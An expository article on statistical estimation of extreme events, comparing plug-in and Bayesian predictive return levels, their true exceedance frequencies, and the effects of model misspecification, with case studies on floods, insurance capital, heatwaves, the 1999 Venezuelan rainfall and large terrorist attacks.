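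The simulation design used by Jonathan and colleagues also favours the average of the levels. They fitted 100,000 simulated samples by maximum likelihood, pooled the estimates, and calculated each summary once from the whole pool, whereas Fawcett and Green computed a new posterior for every simulated record. The average of the levels in Jonathan and colleagues' study is therefore an average of 100,000 plug-in estimates from different records. The pooled estimates are spread around the true parameters, but the posterior from a single record is spread around that record's own estimate, which may be far off. The small bias of their average is thus only weak evidence about the posterior mean that an engineer would get from one record.

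The extrapolation was also severe. They assumed 100 observations a year, so the smallest samples represent a single year of data.

### The largest value in N years

An engineer can also ask how high the largest value in the next N years will be. Northrop and colleagues compare this N-year maximum with the N-year return level, the level that a single year's maximum has probability 1/N of exceeding.

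If the parameters were known, the probability that N yearly maxima all stay below the N-year level would be (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37% for large N. The N-year level would therefore be about the 37th percentile of the N-year maximum, which is below its median. The number of yearly maxima above the level in N years would be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities of about 37%, 37%, 18%, 6% and 1.5%.

Some ocean engineers use this relationship to define the return level as the 37th percentile of the N-year maximum. With known parameters it makes no practical difference which definition they choose, but with uncertain parameters it can make a large one. The predictive distribution of the N-year maximum is

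P(N-year maximum ≤ z | data) = ∫ F(z; θ)^N π(θ | data) dθ

Each θ applies to all N years, so the power N goes inside the integral. F^N is a convex function of F, so by Jensen's inequality the average of F^N is at least the Nth power of the average of F. At the predictive return level the average of F is 1 − 1/N, so the N-year maximum stays below that level with probability at least about 37%. Jonathan and colleagues use this argument to prove that the predictive return level is never below the 37th percentile of the predictive N-year maximum when N is large.

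The gap is wide in the flood example with three possible shapes:

| Quantity for 10,000 years | Height |
|---|---|
| 37th percentile of the predictive maximum | 7.2 m |
| Median of the predictive maximum | 7.8 m |
| Predictive return level | 13.2 m |

The largest flood in the next 10,000 years has only a 32% chance of exceeding the predictive 10,000-year level of 13.2 metres. The chance would be 63% for a 10,000-year level calculated from known parameters. The heaviest tail accounts for almost all of the tiny probability of exceeding 13.2 metres in a single year. Over 10,000 years, a flood above that height has about a 95% chance of occurring if the heaviest tail is the true one, and is almost impossible otherwise. But the heaviest tail has only a third of the posterior probability, so it can add at most a third to the chance of exceedance, however heavy it is. The median therefore depends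 mostly on the middle of the posterior, while the predictive return level depends on its most pessimistic part.

Northrop and colleagues found the same pattern in wave data from the North Sea and the Gulf of Mexico. The predictive return level and the median of the N-year maximum were close for 100 years, but the return level was much higher for 1,000 and 10,000 years. In the Gulf, where the medians were implausible at high thresholds, the return levels were even less plausible.

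The median does not show the heavy tail, but an interval for the N-year maximum can. In the flood example, the central 95% predictive interval for the 10,000-year maximum runs from 5.0 to 26.8 metres. *Posterior Predictive Extreme Value Inference using the revdbayes Package* (Northrop, 2026) describes software that computes such intervals from posterior samples. The software can also search for the shortest interval with the same probability, which usually extends less far into a long upper tail.

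Jonathan and colleagues suggest averaging the predictive return level and the 37th percentile, because the first was too high in their simulations and the second too low. In the flood example, the average is 10.2 metres. When the full distributions are available, however, they advise designers to use them throughout the calculation, instead of passing a single return level from one stage to the next, and to estimate the probability that the structure fails during its design life.

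## Testing whether predicted frequencies come true

Checking a single 1-in-200-year level against experience would take too long, but statisticians can test the method that produced it. They apply the method to many data sets and count how often the next observation exceeds the level calculated from each one. If the method is reliable, this happens about once in 200 times.

Suppose a method uses a record to estimate a level q̂ that the next observation should exceed with probability α. If the true parameters are θ, the next observation exceeds q̂ with probability 1 − F(q̂; θ). The average of this probability over all the records that θ could have produced is the true frequency of exceedance, which Jewson and colleagues call the predictive coverage probability. The method is reliable at θ if this average equals α. If it is reliable at every θ, it is also reliable in practice, where θ is unknown.

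Regulators care about this average. The European Union's Solvency II rules require insurers to hold enough capital to keep their yearly probability of insolvency at or below 0.5%. Each insurer estimates this amount from its own limited data, so some hold too much and others too little. In *Failure probability under parameter uncertainty*, Gerrard and Tsanakas (2010) therefore interpret the failure probability as the expected share of insurers whose losses exceed their capital.

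### The true failure rate of plug-in capital

Gerrard and Tsanakas calculated this share for insurers that use plug-in estimates. Suppose losses are exponential with mean m, and an insurer with n past losses wants to stay solvent with probability p. An exponential loss exceeds x with probability e^(−x/m), so an insurer that knew m would hold capital of mL, where L = ln(1/(1 − p)). This insurer doesn't know m, so it holds m̂L, where m̂ is the average of its past losses.

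For a given record, the next loss exceeds this capital with probability e^(−Lm̂/m). The ratio m̂/m is the average of n independent exponential variables with mean 1, whatever the value of m. The probability is therefore a product of n independent factors of the form e^(−LE/n), where E is one of these variables. The average of e^(−tE) is 1/(1 + t), so averaging over all possible records gives

true failure probability = [1 + (1/n) ln(1/(1 − p))]^(−n)

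A regulator can use the formula without knowing the mean, which has dropped out. With ten past losses and a target of 0.1%, L is 6.91 and the true failure probability is 1.691⁻¹⁰, or 0.52%, more than five times the target.

For normal losses, the insurer holds μ̂ + σ̂Φ⁻¹(p), where μ̂ and σ̂ are the maximum likelihood estimates and Φ⁻¹(p) is the percentile of the standard normal distribution. The gap between the next loss and the sample mean, divided by its estimated standard deviation, has a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. If T is the cumulative distribution function of that t distribution, the true failure probability is

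1 − T(√((n − 1)/(n + 1)) · Φ⁻¹(p))

The table shows the results of both formulas.

| Past losses | Exponential, target 0.5% | Normal, target 0.5% | Exponential, target 0.1% | Normal, target 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.42% | 2.24% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| 20 | 0.91% | 1.21% | 0.26% | 0.42% |
| 50 | 0.65% | 0.74% | 0.15% | 0.20% |
| 100 | 0.57% | 0.61% | 0.13% | 0.14% |

(The published table has 0.80% for normal losses with 50 observations and a 0.5% target, but the formula gives 0.74%.)

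A heavier tail does not necessarily raise the failure rate. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with a known minimum, their logarithms are exponential after a shift, and taking logarithms never changes which of two amounts is larger. An insurer with Pareto losses therefore fails exactly as often as one with exponential losses, although its shortfall when it fails may be much bigger. Similarly, lognormal losses give the same failure rates as normal ones.

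The number of unknown parameters seems to matter more. If the insurer with normally distributed losses knows the mean and estimates only the standard deviation, its failure rate with ten losses and a 0.5% target falls from 2.24% to 1.38%, close to the exponential figure.

The estimation method can also matter. Gerrard and Tsanakas simulated 10 million records from a Weibull distribution with two unknown parameters. With ten losses and a 0.1% target, the failure rate was 3.24% with maximum likelihood and 1.29% with probability-weighted moments, which use weighted averages of the ordered data. The gap was about two percentage points at each of the three targets they tried. A small share of very bad fits would produce that pattern, so the simulation may exaggerate the weakness of maximum likelihood. With 20 losses, the rates were 0.75% and 0.58%.

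### Accurate estimates can give unreliable levels

The plug-in estimate of the 1-in-100 level from ten exponential losses is correct on average (unbiased), yet the next loss exceeds it 2.3% of the time instead of 1%.

An unbiased estimate of the probability does even worse. If n past losses add up to S, the unbiased estimate of the probability that a loss exceeds x is (1 − x/S)^(n−1) for x below S, and zero above it. With ten losses, this estimate falls to 1% at about four times the average loss, but the next loss exceeds that level 3.4% of the time.

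Smith (1997), in *Predictive Inference, Rare Events and Hierarchical Models*, found a similar conflict between reliability and mean squared error, another common measure of accuracy. He was interested in what a small predictive probability means because he had recently calculated one for a running record. In 1993 the Chinese runner Wang Junxia ran 3,000 metres in 486.11 seconds, breaking the women's record of 502.62 seconds. Robinson and Tawn had estimated the best time any woman could achieve in the long run, and their 95% confidence intervals included Wang's time. Smith instead used earlier results to predict the best time of 1993, and found that even if someone broke the record that year, the probability of a time as fast as Wang's was about 0.06%. The two results are compatible, since a time can be within human limits and still be very unlikely in a particular year.

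Smith then asked whether a figure like 0.06% corresponds to any long-run frequency. For exponential data with the prior 1/λ it does, because Bayesian predictive intervals contain the next observation exactly as often as stated. But in large samples, the predictive probability has a larger mean squared error than the plug-in probability as an estimate of the true exceedance probability whenever that true probability is below about 18%.

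In the family of estimates that Smith considered, ((S − 2x)/(S − x))ⁿ had the smallest squared error for very rare events. It is lower than the plug-in estimate. If an insurer with ten past losses used it to set a 1-in-100 level, the next loss would exceed that level about 9% of the time. Squared error favours low estimates here because an underestimate of a tiny probability cannot be off by more than the probability itself, while an overestimate can be off by much more. An insurer that wants to fail no more often than it has promised should therefore not choose its method by squared error.

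Jewson and colleagues give two further reasons to aim for reliability instead of low bias. First, reliability can be checked against observed outcomes, whereas bias is measured against the true level, which nobody ever learns. Second, bias is an average over repeated records from the same river or portfolio, but each river has only one record. Frequencies can be combined across rivers with different parameters, so the government with 1,000 flood defences could budget for ten failures a year if its levels were reliable, but not if they were merely unbiased.

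### Restoring the stated frequency

Gerrard and Tsanakas propose two remedies. The first is to keep the plug-in method but aim for a higher percentile. An insurer with ten exponential losses would have to use the 99.995th percentile to achieve a true solvency probability of 99.9%. The regulator would need to set a different percentile for each portfolio, depending on the type of distribution and the length of the record. Gerrard and Tsanakas expect that insurers would find this unfair and hard to understand.

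The second remedy is to use the same percentile for everyone but take it from the predictive distribution. For exponential losses with the prior 1/λ, this gives exactly the same capital as the first remedy. With ten losses and a 0.1% target, the insurer needs 9.95 times its average loss instead of 6.91 times, or 44% more.

The frequency is exactly right only with a suitable prior. If the prior for the mean loss m is proportional to m^(−ν), the true failure probability is

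(1 − p)^(n/(n + ν − 1))

This equals the target 1 − p only when ν = 1, which is equivalent to the prior 1/λ. With ten losses and a 0.1% target, a flat prior on the mean (ν = 0) gives a true failure rate of 0.046%, while a flat prior on the rate λ (ν = 2) gives 0.19%. These two priors miss the target by about a factor of two, in opposite directions, although all three priors might seem neutral. Both still come closer than the plug-in method, which gives 0.52%.

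### Right Haar priors

The prior 1/λ is a right Haar prior. These priors exist for models in which simple transformations, such as changes of units, can turn any distribution in the model into any other.

The normal distribution is one of these models. If temperatures are normally distributed in Celsius, they are also normally distributed in Fahrenheit. More generally, multiplying a normal variable by a positive number b and adding a number a gives another normal variable. For any two normal distributions, exactly one choice of a and b turns the first into the second. Each distribution therefore corresponds to one transformation (the one that produces it from the standard normal), and distributions can be combined in the same way as transformations:

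(μ, σ) ∗ (a, b) = (μ + aσ, bσ)

A right Haar prior gives any set of parameter values the same total weight before and after combining each of them with the same (a, b) on the right. For the normal distribution, this operation multiplies both areas in the (μ, σ) plane and σ itself by b. These factors cancel when the density is proportional to 1/σ, so 1/σ is the right Haar prior. Combining on the left multiplies areas by b² instead, so it gives a different prior, 1/σ².

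The right-hand version gives exact reliability. For normal data, the ratio (Y − x̄)/s, where Y is the next observation, is unaffected by a change of units, so its distribution over repeated records is the same whatever μ and σ are. With the prior 1/σ, the Bayesian predictive distribution of the ratio is identical to this repeated-sampling distribution. If a level x̄ + cs has a predictive exceedance probability of 1%, the next observation therefore exceeds it in 1% of repeated records. With the left-hand prior 1/σ², the two distributions differ, and after ten observations a level with a stated exceedance probability of 0.1% is exceeded in about 0.17% of repeated records.

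Jewson and colleagues credit the general result to Severini, Mukerjee and Ghosh, who published it in 2002 and built on work from the 1960s. The result covers the exponential, normal, lognormal, logistic, Gumbel and Weibull distributions, among others. It also covers the generalised extreme-value (GEV) distribution if the shape parameter is known.

### Tests on twelve models

Jewson and colleagues used simulation to measure reliability for 12 models. For each model, they chose true parameters, simulated 5,000 records of 50 values, and used each record to estimate levels for return periods of 2 to 200 years. They then calculated from the true distribution how often a new value would exceed each estimated level, and averaged these frequencies over the records. They ran the procedure three times to check that the results were stable.

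With maximum likelihood plug-in estimates, new values exceeded the high levels too often in all 12 models. The table gives the true return periods for two of them.

| Stated return period | Normal | GEV with unknown shape |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 40 years | 36 years |
| 100 years | 74 years | 59 years |
| 150 years | 106 years | 76 years |
| 200 years | 135 years | 89 years |

The 135-year figure agrees with Gerrard and Tsanakas's formula, which gives 0.74%, or one in 135. If a government built 1,000 flood defences to plug-in 200-year levels from the GEV model, it would expect five failures a year but get about 11.

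Other point estimates, such as an unbiased variance estimate for the normal distribution or probability-weighted moments for the GEV, helped very little. One could also relabel the estimated 200-year level as an 89-year level, but for the GEV the right label depends on the unknown true shape parameter.

Ten of the 12 models have a right Haar prior. For most of them, Bayesian predictions with that prior matched the stated frequencies as closely as the simulation could measure. In a few cases, new values exceeded the levels slightly too often because the researchers approximated the predictive integral.

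The two exceptions were the GEV and generalised Pareto (GP) distributions with unknown shape, which people use most for extremes. A change of units alters the location and scale of these distributions but not the shape, so it cannot turn a tail with an upper limit into a heavy one. The models therefore fall into separate groups, one for each shape. Each group has a right Haar prior, 1/σ, but the theory gives no rule for weighting one shape against another.

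The team therefore looked for a workable prior by trial and error. For the GEV they tested three options:

- **The prior 1/σ with a flat prior on the shape.** This was the most reliable. With 50 values its levels were slightly too cautious, and with 100 values they were almost exactly right.
- **The prior 1/σ with the shape fixed at its maximum likelihood estimate.** This was better than the plug-in method, but new values still exceeded the high levels far too often. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from uncertainty about the shape.
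- **Jeffreys' prior**, a standard neutral choice that gives the same predictions however the analyst parameterizes the model. It did worse than the plug-in method.

For the generalized Pareto (GP) distribution, the flat prior on the shape also did much better than maximum likelihood, although new values exceeded the levels predicted for long return periods slightly too often.

The poor result for Jeffreys' prior shows that averaging over a posterior does not by itself make predictions reliable. Even the flat prior was noticeably less accurate with only 25 values. With so few values, a simpler model sometimes predicted GEV data better than the GEV itself. The Gumbel distribution (a GEV with a shape of exactly zero) did so, for example, when the true shape was close to zero.

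These tests stop at 200 years and use independent data. Fawcett and Green found much larger errors in some predictive levels in simulations that went up to 10,000 years and included dependent data.

### The 2018 heatwave at De Bilt

Weather records often contain a trend, and the theory extends to this case. For a normal distribution whose mean changes linearly with global temperature, the right Haar prior is still 1/σ, and the predictive level for a year with global temperature r₀ is

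trend value at r₀ + t·σ̂·√(1 + 1/n + R₀/R)

Here t is a percentile of the t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom, R₀ is the squared distance of r₀ from the average global temperature in the record, and R is the sum of the squared distances from that average over all recorded years. The term R₀/R represents uncertainty about the slope of the trend. In a steadily warming climate, the latest years are among the furthest from the average, so this uncertainty is large for the years people need to predict.

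Jewson and colleagues fitted such models to the 122-year De Bilt temperature record to estimate how unusual the 2018 heatwave was there. They compared the models using the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. The normal distribution with a trend ranked first, followed by the GEV and the logistic distribution, each with a trend in location. The estimated GEV shape parameter was −0.32, which implies an upper limit and makes the distribution look fairly similar to a normal one.

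The heatwave's peak in these data was 29.7 °C. In the climate of 2022, the plug-in GEV gives such a temperature a return period of 90 years. The preferred predictive models give 44 years for the normal distribution, 52 for the GEV and 34 for the logistic. (The paper is inconsistent about which of the last two has 34 years and which has 52. It also reports that the normal model gives shorter return periods than the GEV, which is possible only if the GEV figure is 52.)

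Within the GEV model, allowing for parameter uncertainty raises the yearly probability of such a heatwave from 1.1% to 1.9%. The range of return periods from 34 to 52 years comes from the choice of model. At a return period of 90 years, the predictive GEV probabilities are still well inside the plug-in curve's confidence band, and they leave it only beyond about 1,500 years. The band therefore can't be used to tell that plug-in probabilities tend to be too low. One heatwave is not enough to determine which return period is right, and the evidence for the shorter ones comes from the simulations.

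### What happens as records grow

The formulas and simulations so far assume that the data follow the fitted distribution exactly, but the GEV and GP distributions only approximate real data. Other theoretical work accounts for this approximation, though its results hold only in the limit of large samples.

In *Empirical Bayes inference for the block maxima method*, Padoan and Rizzelli (2022) let both the number of maxima, k, and the number of observations behind each maximum grow. They prove that the predictive distribution of the next maximum approaches the true one, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√k. Predictive return levels also approach the true levels. If the approximation error vanishes fast enough, the share of credible intervals that contain the true return level approaches the stated probability.

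These results hold for a fixed range of exceedance probabilities, so they do not apply when an engineer extrapolates to rarer events as her record grows. With k = 50 yearly maxima, 1/√k is 0.14, which is too large to tell us much about the accuracy of a 0.5% probability.

For peaks above a threshold, *Asymptotic theory for Bayesian inference and prediction* (2023) proved that the posterior concentrates around the true parameters. Building on this, Padoan and Rizzelli (2025), in *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold*, proved that a 95% predictive interval for a future peak will contain that peak 95% of the time in the limit. They also proved tail equivalence, which means that the ratio of the predicted to the true exceedance probability approaches 1. This can hold even for levels beyond all the data, and for rare events it is a stronger guarantee than a small absolute error.

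The analyst can extrapolate only so far. For heavy tails, if a level is r times rarer than the threshold, the natural logarithm of r has to be small compared with √k, where k is now the number of peaks. With 100 peaks and a level 1,000 times rarer than the threshold, the logarithm is 6.9 and √k is 10, so the logarithm is not small compared with √k.

The guaranteed accuracy also improves very slowly. Suppose an analyst with 10,000 observations fits the model to the largest 100 and predicts peaks above a threshold that about ten observations exceed. The theory bounds the coverage error by a quantity that shrinks like n^(−1/16), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For n = 10,000, n^(−1/16) is still 0.56. The actual error may be far smaller, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

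Padoan and Rizzelli prove nearly the same guarantees for plug-in predictions, because parameter uncertainty disappears as the sample grows. Large-sample theory therefore gives little reason to prefer the predictive method to the plug-in one. The reasons to prefer it come from the exact formulas and simulations for short records.

*Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak, 2025) applies the predictive method to 2,341 daily economic losses from floods, storms and extreme temperatures in the European Union between 1980 and 2023. It estimates a 95% probability that another loss at least as severe as the worst 1% would be between about €5 billion and €37 billion. The range includes the largest loss in the data, €35.15 billion in Germany in July 2021, but this does not test the method because that loss was used to fit the model. Only about 23 losses in 44 years belong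 to the worst 1%, so collecting enough new ones for a test would take decades.

### Reliability is an average over records

A reliable method can still give a badly wrong level for a particular record. For example, the insurer with ten exponential losses sets a 1-in-100 level from the predictive distribution with the prior 1/λ. Over all possible records, the next loss exceeds this level exactly 1% of the time. But the true probability of exceeding it is below 0.01% for 5% of records and above 4.2% for another 5%. The level is too low for about 27% of records, and their exceedance probabilities are high enough to bring the average up to 1%.

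The average also does not show whether failures happen together. Suppose 1,000 sites have the same distribution. If each site's level comes from its own record, the errors largely cancel and about ten sites fail in a typical year. If every level comes from the same ten observations, all the sites share one error. The expected number of failures per year is still ten, but there is a 5% chance that the shared level is so low that more than 42 sites fail per year on average.

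Gerrard and Tsanakas consider two insurers that each have ten exponential losses and set plug-in capital with a target failure probability of 0.5%. Pooling their data lowers each insurer's failure probability from 1.42% to 0.91%. But the probability that both fail stays at about 1 in 4,900, because they now share the same estimation error. It would fall to about 1 in 12,000 if their failures were still independent after pooling.

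The exact results also hold only if the analyst has chosen the right family of distributions, and both teams assume independent observations. Gerrard and Tsanakas note that their failure rates may be a best case, since an insurer that is also unsure of the family could fail more often.

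## When a narrow credible band is wrong about the tail

With real data, nobody knows which family of distributions is right. The posterior π(θ | data, M) and the predictive distribution p(y | data, M) both depend on the assumed model M, although most authors leave M out of the notation. A credible band shows which return levels are probable if M is right. It makes no allowance for M being wrong, so it can be very narrow and still be far from the true levels.

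### A precise estimate of the wrong level

Suppose an analyst has 10,000 independent measurements from a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has mean 0 and standard deviation √3 (about 1.73). She assumes they come from a normal distribution, and her sample happens to have the true mean and standard deviation. She wants to know the level that one measurement in 10,000 exceeds.

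For a normal distribution this level is μ + 3.72σ, which gives 6.44. The posterior standard deviation is about 0.0173 for μ and 0.0122 for σ, so for the level it is

√(0.0173² + (3.72 × 0.0122)²) ≈ 0.049

The 95% credible interval runs from about 6.35 to 6.54, but the true level is 22.2. About one measurement in 264 exceeds 6.44, which is 38 times as often as she believes.

With a million measurements, her interval would shrink to about ±0.01 around the same wrong value. Averaging over the parameters gives her a predictive t distribution with 9,999 degrees of freedom, which raises the 1-in-10,000 level by only 0.003.

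Her 95% predictive interval, about 3.39 either side of zero, contains 95.7% of new measurements, so she would not notice the problem by checking ordinary predictions. She would notice it if she counted the largest values, because about 38 of her 10,000 measurements should be above 6.44 and the normal model predicts one. With only 50 measurements, however, there is an 83% chance that none would be above 6.44, and most records of floods and storms are closer in length to 50 measurements than to 10,000.

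### What the posterior converges to

*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) gives the general result. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the member of the assumed family that is closest to the true distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p* is the true density, the divergence is

K(θ) = ∫ p*(y) log[p*(y) / f(y | θ)] dy

K(θ) is the average, over data from the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the true density and the model's density. The closest normal distribution is the one with the true mean and variance, so the analyst ends up with a standard deviation of 1.73. Values that occur once in 10,000 times have little weight in this average, so the closest member of the family can give them a probability that is off by a large factor.

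The width of the posterior can be wrong too. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) describes a theorem that Kleijn and van der Vaart published in 2012. Under certain conditions, the posterior is approximately normal around the maximum likelihood estimate, with a width that depends on how sharply K(θ) curves at its minimum. If the model is wrong, the estimate may vary between data sets by more or less than that width implies, so the share of 95% credible intervals that contain even the closest parameter value can be arbitrarily far from 95%.

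A wrong model can produce intervals that are too wide or too narrow, according to *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023). In the Student t example they are too narrow. The analyst's 95% credible interval for σ is ±0.024, but occasional huge values make the sample standard deviation vary by more than that between samples.

### Where false precision comes from

One reason a narrow credible band can be wrong about the tail is that the likelihood has one factor for each observation, and most observations are unremarkable, so a model with two or three parameters fits mainly to them. Keeping only the peaks above a high threshold reduces the problem, but most of those peaks are only slightly above it. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, point out that at the thresholds and block lengths people use, the best-fitting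 shape parameter differs from its limiting value, so extrapolating far beyond the data gives biased levels.

Analysts can also create false precision by fixing the shape parameter at zero. Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2023), in *Reparameterization of extreme value framework for improved Bayesian workflow*, show how much difference this makes for the Garonne river in France. In daily flows for December to May from 1915 to 2013, they found 182 separate floods above 2,000 cubic metres per second. The posterior mean of the shape was 0.015, with a 95% credible interval from −0.120 to 0.164. Zero is well inside this interval, so an engineer might reasonably use the simpler model with an exponential tail.

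When Moins and colleagues fixed the shape at zero, the estimated return levels hardly changed, but their credible intervals became much narrower. With the shape unknown, the interval for the 1,000-year flow was wider than the estimate itself, 9,266 cubic metres per second. The shape accounts for most of that width. If the other two parameters stay at their posterior means, moving the shape from one end of its interval to the other changes the 1,000-year flow from about 6,900 to 14,400. The data are compatible with a shape of zero, but they are also compatible with both of those flows. Fixing the shape removes this uncertainty from the graph without adding any evidence about the river.

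Counting clustered events as independent has a similar effect. A storm that lasts several days can put several values above the threshold. The usual measure of this clustering is the extremal index, which is one divided by the average cluster size (Süveges, 2009, *Statistical analysis of clusters of extreme events*). If storms produce four high values on average, 200 values above the threshold come from only 50 storms. An analyst who treats all 200 as independent will get intervals about half as wide as they should be if the values within a storm carry nearly the same information. Moins and colleagues avoided this by merging high flows within three days of each other and keeping only the largest.

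Finally, the distribution may have changed during the record or may change after it. A model without a trend estimates a kind of average over past conditions, and a longer record makes that average more precise but no more relevant. For a Gumbel distribution, raising the location by one unit of scale multiplies the probability of exceeding a very high level by about e, or 2.7, so the old 100-year level becomes roughly a 37-year level. For Venice, where the sea is rising and the ground is sinking, Belzile and Davison let the location parameter change linearly with the year. This helps only if the trend is linear and continues.

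### The Venezuelan rainfall disaster of December 1999

Maiquetía airport is on the Caribbean coast of Venezuela, close to a steep mountain range. After an unusually wet fortnight, its gauge recorded 120, 410.4 and 290 millimetres of rain on 14, 15 and 16 December 1999. Landslides and debris flows killed an estimated 30,000 people in the coastal state of Vargas. (The daily figures add up to 820 millimetres, while Belzile and Davison put the three-day total at about 911. The storm also broke recording equipment, so the totals are uncertain.)

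The rain on 15 December was almost three times the previous daily maximum. Until then, simple extreme-value techniques had given "no particular cause for concern" (Coles and Pericchi, 2003, *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*). The usual model for yearly maxima was the Gumbel distribution, which fixes the shape parameter at zero, and the standard checks showed nothing wrong with its fit.

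*A case for a reassessment of the risks of extreme hydrological hazards* (Sisson, Pericchi and Coles, 2005) compares several analyses of the data from before the disaster. The table gives the return period that each analysis implies for a day with 410.4 millimetres of rain.

| Data and model | Method | Return period |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly maxima, Gumbel | Plug-in | 17,600,000 years |
| Yearly maxima, Gumbel | Predictive | 2,170,000 years |
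| Yearly maxima, GEV | Plug-in | 4,280 years |
| Yearly maxima, GEV | Predictive | 660 years |
| Daily rain above a threshold, same all year | Predictive | 260 years |
| Daily rain above a threshold, two seasons | Predictive | 131 years |

Averaging over the parameters shortens the return period by a factor of about eight for the Gumbel distribution and six for the GEV. Letting the shape vary shortens the plug-in return period by a factor of about 4,100. An engineer who used the Gumbel distribution and fully accounted for parameter uncertainty would still have concluded that such a day comes once in two million years.

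The last two rows use much more of the record because they include every day above a threshold since 1961. The two-season model also allows for a wet and a dry season whose dates are unknown. Mixing the seasons had hidden the greater risk in one of them. Coles, Pericchi and Sisson (2003) conclude in *A fully probabilistic approach to extreme rainfall modeling* that the rainfall was "extreme, but not implausible given the historical evidence".

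Sisson and colleagues put the predictive probability of at least one such day in 50 years at around one third. Treating the years as independent, each with a probability of 1/131, gives 32%. The probability should be somewhat lower because all 50 years share the same unknown parameters, but it would still be too high for a planner to ignore.

These analyses left out the data from December 1999, but the analysts chose their models after the disaster, when they knew that a return period of millions of years was absurd. Süveges and Davison (2010) show in *Model misspecification in peaks over threshold analysis* that other defensible choices give very different answers. They object that Coles and Pericchi used a threshold that about 4% of days exceed, even though the fitted parameters became stable only at much higher thresholds. They also note that the analysis ignored clustering. Belzile and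 Davison later found only very weak dependence between heavy rain on successive days, so the choice of threshold looks like the more serious problem.

Süveges and Davison tested many combinations of threshold and clustering rule on data from December to April and found two that seemed acceptable. They fitted a generalised Pareto distribution with each.

| Days above the threshold | Shape before December 1999 | Return period of 410.4 mm | Shape with December 1999 | Return period of 410.4 mm |
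|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.27 | 600 years | 0.50 | 65 years |
| 1% | −0.03 | 30 million years | 0.27 | 300 years |

Neither of the fits to the earlier data looked poor, yet the return periods they give differ by a factor of 50,000. The fit with the higher threshold should be closer to the theoretical limit, but it gives the absurd return period.

Süveges and Davison suggest that the record mixes different kinds of rain. A common, light-tailed kind could supply most of the values around the higher threshold, while a rarer, heavy-tailed kind usually produces less rain but occasionally produces an enormous amount. A single extreme-value distribution would then describe whichever kind dominates above the chosen threshold. *Dragon-kings* (2012) summarises their later model, which sorts the rainfall clusters into one heavy-tailed type, consisting of long rainy periods, and two single-day types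 with an upper limit. On this account, the usual models failed because they described the tail badly and mishandled clusters of extreme days.

Belzile and Davison instead estimated the median of the largest daily rainfall in 50 years. Using data from 142 days with more than 27 millimetres of rain, all before the disaster, they estimated 148 millimetres, with a 95% confidence interval from 109 to 247. A refined method gave an interval from 120 to 261. Both intervals are far below 410.4 millimetres, but that alone does not prove them wrong, because they are intervals for a median, which the largest value should exceed in half of all 50-year periods. Judging whether 410.4 millimetres was surprising requires the predictive distribution of the 50-year maximum.

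Adding the disaster to the data also makes the estimated risk too high if analysts stop collecting data and start work because the disaster happened, since the record then always ends with an extreme value. Belzile and Davison corrected for this by treating the record as one that would end on the first day with more than 282 millimetres of rain. Their estimates then became much more precise, and the 1999 rainfall was significantly larger than the median 50-year maximum.

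A narrow interval can also come from faulty computation. In *Extreme limit distribution of truncated models for daily rainfall*, Hernández, Guenni and Sansó fitted a GEV to 49 yearly maxima from Maiquetía, including 1999, and reported a 95% credible interval for the shape from 0.28 to 0.32. With a flat prior, 49 values cannot determine a shape parameter so closely. Sisson and colleagues had 35 maxima for San Juan in Puerto Rico and got a posterior standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.01 for Maiquetía. At a second Venezuelan site, with 48 maxima and a scale of about 14 millimetres, Hernández and colleagues report a location parameter accurate to 0.02 millimetres. An error of a few millimetres would be normal. Their simulation probably explored only a small part of the posterior.

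### Heatwaves above a fitted upper limit

The fitted models made the event in Venezuela almost impossible, and a model fitted to yearly maximum temperatures can make the next record heatwave completely impossible. The fitted shape parameter for these temperatures is usually negative, as at De Bilt, which gives the GEV an upper limit at μ − σ/ξ. During the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of North America, temperatures at some places exceeded the limits fitted to earlier years, so the plug-in probability of such temperatures was zero.

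The limit is very sensitive to the shape. At a shape of −0.32, the De Bilt estimate, it is 3.1 scale units above the location parameter. At −0.2 it is 5 units above, and a few decades of data are rarely enough to distinguish these two shapes. The fitted limit has to be above every temperature in the record, because the likelihood would be zero if any observation exceeded it. But future temperatures can still exceed it, so a short record without a severe heatwave can easily produce a limit that is too low.

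A fitted upper limit may also exist only because the threshold is too low. The normal distribution has no upper limit, and the shape parameter for its extremes approaches zero as the threshold rises. But under the local approximation that Belzile and Davison describe, the generalised Pareto distribution that best matches the normal just above two standard deviations has a shape of about −0.16, which puts its upper limit at 4.7 standard deviations. A normal variable exceeds that level about once in 700,000 draws. At a threshold of four standard deviations, the matching shape is about −0.05.

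The predictive distribution has no sharp cut-off at the estimated limit because it averages over parameter values with higher limits or none. The probability it gives to temperatures above that limit still depends on the prior for the shape parameter and on whether the model includes the right causes of change.

*Explaining the unexplainable* (2023) therefore uses a richer model for the 2021 heatwave. Its GEV parameters depend on several climate variables, so the upper limit changes from year to year. The model also accounts for similarities between neighbouring places, both in their long-term climate and during individual heatwaves. Neighbouring stations can provide evidence about the shape parameter that a single station lacks. But one weather system affects many stations at once, so a hundred stations provide much less information than a hundred independent records.

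### An attack as large as 11 September 2001

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They asked how likely it was that at least one attack in this period would kill 2,749 or more people, the reported death toll in New York on 11 September 2001. The next largest attack in the data killed about 500.

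They removed the New York attack and drew a new data set at random, with replacement, from the rest. They fitted a tail model to the attacks in the new data set that killed at least ten people and calculated the probability of at least one attack of the required size. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the probabilities. The average over resampled data sets plays much the same role as an average over a posterior. The table shows the results for three tail models and for a second version of the power law, in which they also used the data to estimate where the tail begins.

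| Tail model | Probability, 1968–2007 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 11% | 6% to 17% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Power law | 30% | 20% to 41% |
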